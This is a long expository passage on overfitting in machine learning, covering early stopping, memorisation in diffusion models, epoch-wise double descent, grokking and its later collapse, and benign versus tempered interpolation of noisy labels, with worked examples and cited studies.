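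Montanari and Urbani conclude that overfitting starts later in larger networks, but their comparison holds n/(md) fixed, so a network twice as wide also trains on twice as many examples. Their result therefore does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed dataset. For bounded σ, they prove rigorously that the generalisation gap is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m. This bound guarantees a small gap only up to times well below m^(1/4), whereas their theory predicts that the gap stays small until times of order m.

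A network can lose a feature it has learned without overfitting. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analysed a similar network trained on fresh examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorise. Its alignment with the hidden direction could still rise and then decay to zero, depending on the nonlinear part of the target, and larger initial output weights made this less likely. In the paper's limiting equations, the alignment and the output weights both change in directions that reduce the expected loss on new data, so the test loss cannot rise while the feature disappears. Test loss does rise in Montanari and Urbani's model, because the network is trained repeatedly on a finite set of noisy examples.

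Noise in the training data also prevents a network from converging to the true function. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied small networks that can represent that function exactly. When the weights do so, the only remaining errors are the noise terms. The slope of the training loss with respect to each weight is then an average of these terms, each multiplied by the network's sensitivity to that weight. With Gaussian noise, the probability that this average is exactly zero is nil, so training keeps changing the weights even if it comes close to the true function.

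### Two time scales in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, provide a test on a realistic network. During training, the developers add noise to real images and the network learns to predict the added noise. Even though the targets contain no labelling mistakes, a network that reaches the exact minimum of the training loss can only regenerate its training images.

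Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a 4-million-weight U-Net, a standard image network, on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They counted an image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

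Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. Memorised images appeared much later, after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate, a network trained on 1,000 images begins to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 images after about 3 million. The model generates good new faces between these two points, and this window grows linearly with the number of training images. With fewer than about 330 images there would be no window, because copying would begin before quality peaked.

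Test loss began to rise somewhat before the copies appeared, and the training time before this rise also grew in proportion to the number of images. With 32,768 images, test loss was still close to training loss after 11 million steps.

Larger datasets delay memorisation, and not simply because the network trains on each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the training using every image in every update, so that after any given number of steps all the networks had trained on each of their images equally often. The delay still grew in proportion to the number of images.

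Wider networks learned and memorised faster, and both times shrank in inverse proportion to the width over a range from 1 to 16 million weights. A larger network trained on the same data therefore starts memorising sooner. Montanari and Urbani's fixed ratio leaves out this comparison, but the two results agree on the length of the window relative to the learning time. In Montanari and Urbani's model, the ratio between the two times grows in proportion to m, and therefore to n/d, the number of examples per input dimension.

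The explanation is close to the one for linear regression. Bonnaire and colleagues solved a simplified model in which the first layer has random, frozen weights and only the second layer trains. They found that its eigenvalues fall into separate groups. A few large ones correspond to broad features of the data distribution, which the model learns quickly. A second group corresponds to features of the particular training sample, which take longer to learn as the number of examples grows. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) reports that in random-feature regression with noisy targets, too, the best stopping time depends on the noise level and not on the amount of data or the size of the model.

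Stopping early matters little once the training set exceeds a threshold that depends on the network, because the network then cannot represent the memorising solution and does not memorise however long it trains. In the simplified model, some overfitting remains even above this threshold. Most of the face experiments used SGD, whereas developers usually train diffusion models with Adam. The two time scales also appeared with Adam on synthetic data, but after far fewer steps.

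Memorisation comes later than overfitting, so a model that produces no copies of its training data may still be overfitting. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model of very wide networks with fixed features. Test loss is lowest at a training time proportional to the input dimension d, when the network has learned the main patterns of variation in the data. After that, the network gradually loses them.

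At much longer training times, which scale as a higher power of d, the training loss approaches zero because the model fits a narrow bump around each training example. The model still doesn't copy these examples, because the images it generates never come close enough to one to fall within its bump. But it no longer reproduces the data distribution. Copying begins only at training times that grow faster than any power of d.

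Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also point out that the reason to stop early here is that the regression problem's exact solution is the wrong one, not that the data are noisy, since the problem is almost noiseless. That fits the failure view, because copying minimises the objective itself. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a compatible result, finding that overfitting harms these models but starts late enough for early stopping to prevent it.

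### Stopping early and changing the objective

Training does not always have a good intermediate stopping point. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, analysed a linear student and teacher whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Depending on the signal's strength and this unevenness, the signal never becomes detectable in the student's weights, appears and stays, or appears for a limited time before noise hides it again. The stopping time determines whether the signal survives only in the last case.

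Test error does not always rise late in training, even when many labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random cat or dog labels. In small and shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually declined as the network fitted the cars. In large, deep networks, it peaked after the network had fitted every random label and declined little afterwards. The pattern held when the random labels were given to cats and dogs instead of cars, and under several other training procedures.

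They then derived an exact condition for when this happens in a simpler learner, a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The method uses the linear part of this measure to learn the rule that the examples share. The rest acts almost separately on each training example, so it can fit a wrong label with little effect on other inputs. If the linear part is too strong relative to the rest, test error falls and then rises. Otherwise it falls throughout training.

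The boundary between when it is best to train to the end and when it is better to stop early depends only on the share of random labels. For one kernel, training to the end was best when fewer than about 26% of the labels were random. Above that share, early stopping improved the result by at most a few tenths of a percentage point over most of the range Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted. They do not claim that deep networks avoid the rise in test error for the same reason. Test error can also fall again after rising, so a rise does not always predict the final test error.

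In all of these theories, the best stopping time is the one that someone who knew the true test error would choose. Developers estimate that time from held-out data, so stopping a run at the right moment this way uses more information than the training set contains.

In *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compute a stopping time for linear regression from the training data alone. They take an upper bound on the expected loss, equal to the training loss plus a penalty for the size of the weights, and stop when that bound first reaches a minimum. But such a rule gives the same stopping time in both of the cases above, where identical training data came from a true second weight of 0.1 or of 1. The penalty adds an assumption that the data can't provide, which is that small weights are more likely.

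Once that assumption is explicit, training doesn't need to stop early. In the two-direction example, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the weights to the loss changes the final weights from ŵ_i to ŵ_i·λ_i/(λ_i + 0.1). The new minimum is at (0.955, 0.1), where the excess test error is 0.002, slightly lower than at the best point on the original path. The model stays there however long training continues. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, too, a well-chosen penalty gives a strictly lower test error than the best stopping time whenever early stopping helps.

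Low test error partway through training shows that the overfitting was avoidable, but avoiding it would have required an extra assumption or extra data, not a better search for the minimum of the same loss.

More data directly addresses the cause of overfitting. As the sample in the linear example grows, its second eigenvalue approaches the population value of 1 and the noise in both estimates shrinks. The least-squares solution then approaches the true weights, so training to the end becomes safe.

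## When test error falls a second time

Test error that has risen during training sometimes falls again if training continues. This is called epoch-wise double descent. (Trefethen's polynomials show the other kind of double descent, in which error falls again as the model grows.) Epoch-wise double descent is important evidence for the path view, because test error falls again without any new data.

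### Double descent over training time

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019) trained ResNet18s and five-layer convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In some runs, they first gave a fraction of the training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training. At 20% label noise, about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. They trained the ResNets with Adam for up to 4,000 epochs and the convolutional networks with SGD for 500,000 steps, mostly without weight decay.

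With 20% noise on CIFAR10, how test error changed during training depended on the network's width. In wide ResNets, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the time the network could just fit all the training labels, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which only barely fitted the labels by the end of training, it fell and then rose but did not fall again. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the labels, and their test error fell throughout.

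| Data | Network | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | No second fall | Second fall | Second fall |
| CIFAR10 | Five-layer convolutional | No second fall | Second fall | Second fall |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | No second fall | Second fall | Second fall |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer convolutional | No second fall | Not reported | Not reported |

At 10% noise, test error could end up lower than at its first minimum, so a developer who stopped training at the first rise would have kept a worse network. The second fall also appeared with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, and with three step-size schedules.

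To explain these curves, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure, meaning the network together with its optimiser and training time:

effective model complexity = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of about ε, which it sets to 0.1. Suppose a network can fit up to 20,000 examples in 50 epochs and up to 80,000 in 500. Its effective complexity then grows from 20,000 to 80,000, passing the 50,000 examples in the training set. The paper hypothesises that extra complexity lowers test error when complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, but may raise it when the two are about equal. It acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose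 ε and does not fully explain how close the two must be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

They also argue that label noise is not essential. If the wrong labels followed a hidden rule too complicated for the network to learn, they would not be random, but the test curve would look the same. On this account, the curve's shape depends on a mismatch between the data and what the network can represent, and adding noise is a convenient way to create one.

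### Features learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer a different explanation. In linear regression, each direction contributes its own U-shaped curve to the test error. If the model learns one direction much faster than another, the faster direction's curve turns upwards before the other has fallen far. The sum of the two curves can then fall, rise and fall again.

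A model with two weights can show this. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 1), the least-squares solution is (1.1, 1.05), and the inputs vary equally in both directions. Both weights start at zero and follow the gradient-flow formula for linear regression, but the optimiser takes steps a hundred times smaller for the second weight, so the learning speeds are 1 and 0.01.

| Training time | First weight | Second weight | Excess error from first | Excess error from second | Total excess error |
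|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.496 | 0.006 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.093 | 0.051 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.100 | 0.664 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 1.100 | 1.043 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Test error rises because the first weight overshoots its true value at about time 0.6. The error then falls again because the second weight slowly approaches its true value. The first weight never returns to its true value. The training loss has only one minimum, so the second fall does not come from leaving a bad minimum for a good one.

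If both weights learned at speed 1, the excess error would fall to 0.14 at about time 1.2 and then rise to 0.36, with no second fall. If the second weight learned about five times as fast as the first, both would reach their true values at the same time, and the excess error would briefly be zero. All these runs end at the same weights, so the speeds affect only how low the error gets along the way. Choosing the best speeds would require knowing the true weights.

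Heckel and Yilmaz tested this idea on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 with 20% label noise. Its last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. When they gave the last layer a smaller step size, the second fall disappeared and the lowest test error during training decreased. Slowing learning in the later half of a ResNet-18 also removed its double descent. Since the data and the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training path affects the best error a run can reach.

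The two explanations lead to different predictions for small models. A linear model with two weights can't fit 100 noisy examples exactly, so its effective complexity stays far below the number of examples. Under Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, more training should then only lower test error. But the illustration above works just as well with 100 training examples as with three. Heckel and Yilmaz prove their result for linear models with far fewer weights than examples. They also simulated a two-layer network on noiseless data and found a second fall there too. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also uses linear models to investigate double descent over training time.

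The question is less settled for image networks. Changing a layer's step size may also change when the network fits the wrong labels, so the experiment does not rule out a role for effective complexity. Both accounts could be partly right, since test error in wide networks peaks near the point where they fit the training set.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly while doing little better than chance on new data, and then learns to generalise much later. Power, Burda and colleagues first described it in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with about 400,000 weights. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and had to complete the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information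 about numerical order.

Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Validation loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000 before falling again. The validation loss therefore shows double descent, but validation accuracy does not, because it had never been good before its late jump.

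The training labels were correct and followed an exact rule. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 steps might have wrongly concluded that half of the equations were too few to learn division. This supports the path view more strongly than the recoveries on noisy CIFAR10 do, because a single run on the same data went from almost no generalisation to almost perfect generalisation.

The amount of data still determined how long this took. In another task, the network learned to combine permutations of five objects. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the training time by between five and eight. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time.

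The choice of optimiser also affected generalisation. On the permutation task, every method that Power and colleagues tried reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but validation accuracy after 100,000 steps varied widely between methods. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data needed compared with most other methods. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero helped less. The network generalised only when the step size was within about a tenfold range. Step size affects only the training path, whereas weight decay also changes the objective.

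In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss forms an L, low at every size above some threshold, while test loss forms a U, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high. Weight decay then shrinks the weights into the middle range, where test loss is low. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

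The strength of weight decay sets a time scale for this. Most of the experiments by Power and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, which together multiply each weight by 0.999 at every step. If nothing else moved the weights, they would halve in about 700 steps. With a coefficient of 0.01, halving would take about 70,000 steps.

But shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the million-step run on division used no weight decay. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) review competing theories that attribute grokking to the initial weight size, to weight decay, or to competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network. Several recent theories combine these by treating grokking as late feature learning, in which the network first fits the training data while its internal features barely change, and later learns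 features suited to the task.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network trained by plain gradient descent to distinguish one target odour from 200 others. After the network classified every training odour correctly, its margin kept growing and its loss on 20 held-out odours kept falling. Soudry and colleagues had proved that linear classifiers show a similar slow drift towards the maximum margin, even without weight decay.

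Grokking also occurs without neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes. They also induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding input dimensions containing only spurious information. According to a review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), researchers can now solve some linear cases exactly and predict when the jump occurs from the sample size, the strength of regularisation and the geometry of the problem.

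In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) extend the theory to a broad class of networks trained with squared loss and weight decay. They divide the error on new data into three parts. Data error comes from noisy labels and gaps between the training inputs, optimisation error is the remaining training loss, and prediction variation measures how much the learned function oscillates between training examples. Grokking occurs when the optimisation error becomes small before the prediction variation has decayed. The network then has to stay near the minimum of the training loss until the oscillations die down. Because these results are upper bounds on the error, they give sufficient conditions for late generalisation but don't show that those conditions are necessary.

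### Collapse after grokking

A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if training continues. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) first reported this, and Prakash and Martin (2026) studied it in more detail in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, calling it "anti-grokking". They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, with no weight decay and with starting weights eight times their usual size.

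| Task | Test accuracy before grokking | Peak | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Low until about 100,000 steps | Highest near 1 million steps | About 50% |
| Modular addition | 40% | 97% | 68% |

Training accuracy was perfect throughout the later stages of both experiments. Test accuracy collapsed but stayed above chance, which is 10% for ten digits and about 1% for modular addition, so Prakash and Martin overstate the collapse when they describe it as a return to chance.

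They attribute the collapse to a few extremely large weights. To find them, they randomly shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which should destroy any learned pattern, and checked whether abnormally large eigenvalues remained. On the digit task, they found none when accuracy peaked and an average of 7.5 of them in the first layer after the collapse. Some of that layer's neurons by then resembled particular digits, which suggests the network was matching new images against memorised examples.

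A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse on the digit task. Accuracy slipped slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time. Two abnormal eigenvalues still appeared in the first layer and one in the second, so such eigenvalues do not always lead to a large loss of accuracy. Prakash and Martin did not remove the large weights to see whether accuracy returned, which would have tested the cause more directly.

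The collapse is strong evidence that the training path matters, because the same run had earlier reached a much better solution that fitted the training data equally well. Wrong labels cannot have caused the collapse in modular addition, because the equations are exact. The collapse also contradicts the advice to keep training until test error recovers. A developer who trained the digit network for 10 million steps instead of one million would have had a far worse model.

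### Whether networks fit first and simplify later

One interpretation of double descent is that a network first fits the data in a complicated way and then moves to a simpler solution. In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* that a network just able to fit its data can do so in very few ways, while a network with spare capacity can do so in many, and SGD tends to pick a simple one. His follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), applied the idea to training time. He suggested that training first selects for fit to the data and then, after the network can fit all of it, for simplicity.

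Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this explained a second fall within a single run. Whatever leads a network to simple solutions, such as weight decay or the optimiser's bias, operates from the first step, so it is unclear why it should take effect only after the network has fitted the data. Hubinger replied that with more training steps, the optimiser can reach more solutions. He said its bias towards simplicity acts mainly as a tiebreaker among solutions with zero training error, and there are few of these near the peak.

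Shah also objected on mathematical grounds that weight decay alone could not change the test error of some networks once they had fitted the data. These networks, like those that Liao and colleagues rescaled, predict the same classes when all their weights shrink by the same factor.

This rules out an account in which fitting stops and shrinking the weights alone then lowers test error, but not one in which fitting and shrinking act together. As weight decay shrinks the weights, the training loss rises and pushes them back up, but not necessarily in their old proportions, so the predictions can change. Weight decay can't explain most of the original double-descent curves, because those networks were trained without it.

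Some evidence supports a later move towards simplicity. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with 20% label noise. In networks wide enough to fit the data, the Jacobian norm, which measures how sharply outputs change when inputs change slightly, followed test error as it fell, rose and fell again. The networks' functions therefore became smoother during the second fall.

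Test error can also fall a second time without the model becoming simpler. In the two-weight example, the length of the weight vector grows from 1.09 at time 5 to 1.52 at the end, while the excess error falls from 1.25 to 0.36. The error falls because the model finally learns a second part of the pattern. Some networks may fit first and then simplify, but we can't tell from a test curve alone whether a network did that or slowly learned a useful feature.

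A commenter, samsamoa, questioned whether any of this matters in practice, writing that double descent "only appears if you train far longer than necessary". OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the original experiments, also limits the effect to training without early stopping or regularisation. The commenter's description is fair for most of the results, but not for the networks with 10% label noise whose final error was below the first minimum, because they benefited from the extra training.

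### How much a recovery proves

If test error recovers later in a run, the path view is right that the poor score at the peak did not show that the data were inadequate. The experiments do not support the stronger claims that any overfitted network would recover with enough training, or that a recovered network is as good as the data allow.

Many runs do not recover. The medium-sized ResNets never did, and in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, networks below a certain width failed to reduce their test error within 4,000 epochs. Power and colleagues also found operations that their transformer did not learn. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training equations but failed on the rest, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Each experiment had a fixed budget, so a longer run might have succeeded. But no finite run can refute the claim that a network would recover eventually,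 so a failure to recover should count at least somewhat against that claim.

Test error can fall a second time and still be higher than a different training path would have achieved with the same data. In the two-weight example, training with unequal speeds ends at an excess error of 0.36, whereas equal speeds and a well-chosen stopping time would have given 0.14. Heckel and Yilmaz's convolutional network also had a lower best error once they removed its second fall.

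Wrong labels can do lasting harm, even in a network whose test error has fallen a second time. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, longer training can reduce the optimisation error and the prediction variation, but it cannot lower the bound on data error, which depends only on the labels and on how well the training inputs cover the range of possible inputs.

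## What fitting noisy labels costs

For many methods that fit every label, including standard neural networks, some of the damage from fitting wrong labels remains however much training data one adds. This is the best evidence for the view that overfitting is a failure to generalise, since the damage would matter little if it disappeared as the training set grew.

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classified learning methods by the limit their test error approaches on noisy data as the number of training examples grows and the task stays the same. They compared this limit with the Bayes error, the lowest error any predictor could achieve given the noise.

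| Overfitting | Limit of squared error | Limit of classification error, K equally common classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes error | Bayes error | Certain distance-weighted averages of the labels |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes error but finite | Between the Bayes error and chance | Copying the nearest label |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing | A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

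### Copying the nearest label

Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes, and a random 20% of the labels are wrong in both the training data and the test data. If the training data are dense, the closest example almost always belongs to the same true class as the new input. The prediction is then wrong only if that example has a wrong label, so the clean error, measured against the true classes, is 20%. Against the noisy test labels, the prediction counts as an error when exactly one of the two labels is wrong:

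0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

A predictor that used the true rule would have a 20% error rate on the same test, so copying the nearest label adds 12 percentage points. If a share p of the labels is wrong, this method's error rate is 2p(1 − p). More data bring the nearest example closer but don't make its label more reliable, so the error rate stays at 32% even with a billion examples.

Taking a vote among several neighbours removes most of the extra error, but the method then no longer fits every training label.

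| Method, with dense data and 20% wrong labels | Fits every training label | Clean error | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 20% | 32% |
| Majority of the 5 nearest | No | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Majority of a number that slowly grows with the data | No | Approaches 0% | Approaches 20% |

The data therefore contain enough information to recover the true rule. The extra error comes from the objective's requirement to fit every label.

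In *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, Shalizi derives a similar result for squared error. At a training input, an interpolating model predicts the true value plus the noise in that example's label. A fresh measurement at the same input equals the true value plus new noise. The prediction error is the difference between two independent noise terms, each with variance σ², so its expected square is 2σ², compared with σ² for the best possible predictor.

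This holds for every interpolating model, so the training path makes no difference at the training inputs. As Shalizi points out, interpolating models can differ only at new inputs. Nearest neighbour still copies a single noisy label there, and its error stays at 2σ² when the data are dense. In one dimension, joining neighbouring points with straight lines averages two labels instead, which halves the variance of the copied noise midway between the points. Averaged over the whole interval, the variance is two thirds of σ², for a total error of about 1.67σ². A model that combined many more labels could have a lower error still while passing through every training point.

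### Where linear regression can hide the noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when interpolation is nearly harmless for linear models with more weights than examples. They studied the minimum-norm solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly.

Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions, which contain the signal, and weakly in p others, each with a small variance v. Each example's weak components form a pattern that is nearly unique to it. To fit the noise e in one example's label, the minimum-norm solution adds a multiple of that example's pattern to the weights. The pattern's squared length is about pv, so the multiple is about e/(pv).

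A new input has a different fingerprint. The product of two unrelated fingerprints has a typical size of only v√p, so the noise e changes the new prediction by about e/√p. The contributions from n examples are independent, and together they have a variance of about nσ²/p. Estimating the k strong weights adds the usual cost of about kσ²/n. Up to constant factors,

excess error from noise ≈ σ²·(k/n + n/p)

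With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, fitting the noise adds about 2% of σ² to the test error. The model has fitted all the noise, but almost all of it is in directions that hardly affect new predictions.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a version of this for general inputs. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the inputs along each direction, from largest to smallest, the effective rank of the directions after the first k is

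R_k = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², with both sums over i > k

R_k equals the number of directions when these variances are all equal, and gets smaller as they become more unequal. The noise does little damage if and only if the number of strong directions is small compared with n and the effective rank of the rest is large compared with n. The total variance divided by the largest λ must also be small compared with n, or the model may not recover the signal.

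These conditions are hard to meet when the input distribution stays fixed and only the dataset grows. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, going from 1,000 to 50,000 examples raises n/p from 0.01 to 0.5, so the extra data make the noise more harmful. Having infinitely many directions helps only if their variances shrink at almost exactly the right rate. The rate is right if the i-th direction's variance is proportional to 1/(i·ln²(i + 1)), but 1/i^1.1 shrinks too fast. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples.

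*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, a 2022 analysis of the same kind of regression, finds that even with suitable inputs, benign overfitting generally fails when the expected target is not a linear function of those inputs. Minimum-norm linear regression is still the best understood case, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), and much less is known even about linear classification.

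Mallinar and colleagues derived a similar rule for kernel methods, using an approximation from statistical physics. If the variances (here the kernel's eigenvalues) shrink like 1/i^α with α above 1, the squared error of the interpolating solution approaches ασ². Slower decay tends to be benign, and decay faster than every such power is catastrophic. For the Laplace kernel, α is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional inputs, so the excess error is of order σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic. A fixed penalty on the size of the solution makes both kernels benign because they no longer fit the noise exactly.

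### Networks trained on noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues investigated which kind of overfitting occurs in neural networks by training a wide 28-layer ResNet to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR10. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, trained the network until it fitted them all, and measured the clean error on test photographs. They repeated this with 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 40,000 training photographs.

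The clean-error curves settled at a level that rose with the noise, and an eightfold increase in data did not remove this effect. If the overfitting were benign, clean error would have fallen towards zero at every noise level below 50%. Mallinar and colleagues note that the classification curves all seemed to approach lines with a slope of one, meaning that each extra percentage point of wrong labels adds about one point of clean error. On such a line through zero, 20% wrong labels give a clean error of 20% and an error of 32% on noisy labels, the same as nearest neighbour.

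The pattern also appeared with all ten CIFAR10 classes, and on a much simpler task where the network only had to learn a constant. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and every true label was the same. After fitting a few wrong labels, the network still made errors on new points, even with as many as 360,000 training examples.

The errors also occur in the same kinds of photograph as the wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR10 into animals and objects and relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the training labels wrong. A network that fitted every label classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A good classifier would label every cat an animal, since most training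 cats have that label. The interpolating network's predictions were more like random draws from the labels, with the same frequencies as in the training data.

Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in kernel methods and decision trees, and proved a version of it for nearest neighbour. These methods learn in very different ways, so it is hard to attribute their shared pattern of errors to the path gradient descent takes.

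Stopping early prevented most of the harm from noisy labels when Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. As the dataset grew, the clean error of networks stopped at the best epoch approached zero, even with many wrong labels. Networks trained until they fitted every label had errors roughly proportional to the noise.

In a regression experiment where the noise had variance 1, test error began to rise once training error fell below 1, the lowest error possible on new data. The good solutions found before that point had not fitted the noise, so they don't show that a network can fit noise without raising its test error.

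### Whether another interpolating solution would do better

Supporters of the path view can reply that the damage depends on which interpolating solution training reaches. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, prove that it can vary enormously on the same data. Their classifier takes a vote among all the training examples, in which each example's label has the weight

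1/distance^β

The weight becomes infinite as the distance goes to zero, so the classifier fits every training label for any positive β. But β strongly affects its predictions elsewhere. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example grows roughly like i^(1/d), so the weight of that example is about i^(−β/d).

| Exponent | Which examples decide the vote | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| β less than d | Distant examples, because there are so many of them | Catastrophic |
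| β equal to d | Nearby examples, with ever more of them contributing as the data grow | Benign |
| β greater than d | A limited number of the nearest examples | Tempered |

When β equals d, the weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the correct majority among nearby labels eventually outweighs the noise. When β is 2d, the weights are about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the nearest label usually outweighs all the others combined. Barzilai and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that for some tasks the error stays above a fixed level however little noise there is, a broader definition than Mallinar and colleagues use.

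With 20% of labels wrong, the benign value of β brings the error down to 20%, so switching from nearest neighbour to this classifier would remove all 12 extra percentage points of error. Fitting wrong labels therefore doesn't always do lasting harm. This doesn't show that a different training path would prevent such harm in a neural network, because β is part of the method and only one exact value of it is benign.

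For small networks, there is direct evidence that the training path often can't remove the error caused by fitting noisy labels. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied two-layer networks on data where every true label is the same and a share p of the training labels is wrong. With one-dimensional inputs and enough data, they proved that the clean error lies between a constant times p⁵ and another constant times √p. These bounds hold for every solution that gradient flow can approach after fitting the data, whatever the starting weights, and at any width that allows the network to fit the labels.

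With very high-dimensional inputs, the overfitting is generally benign, and in simulations it became benign gradually as the dimension increased. Removing the networks' bias terms, the constants added inside each neuron, could make it catastrophic. The harm from overfitting therefore depended heavily on the data and the architecture here.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies overfitting without a training path. It considers deep networks whose weights are all 0 or 1, trained on labels from a small "teacher" network, with random errors added to a fraction p of them. The expected error on noisy labels of a network picked at random from all those that fit the training labels approaches 2p(1 − p), or 32% when 20% of labels are wrong. Picking the smallest network that fits gives the same result. Neither choice involves an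 optimiser, so an optimiser's bias can't be responsible for the damage.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended this kind of guarantee to randomly chosen networks with continuous weights, even when an adversary picks which labels to corrupt. Their bound on the error is proportional to both the share of corrupted labels and the network's width, so for wide networks it is too loose to give a figure comparable to 32%.

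In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the test error of interpolating networks varied little between repeated runs, as we would expect if overfitting is a failure to generalise. Some optimisers may still reach better interpolating solutions than others, and some settings, such as a large step size, can keep a network from fitting the noise at all. Mallinar and colleagues also leave open whether benign overfitting occurs in ordinary networks on other tasks, and their datasets were of moderate size at most.

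### Robust overfitting

Overfitting is also severe in adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. At each step, an attack searches for the change to each photograph that most raises the loss, and the network trains on the altered photographs. On CIFAR10, the attack is usually limited to changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Robust error is the share of photographs the network gets wrong under attack.

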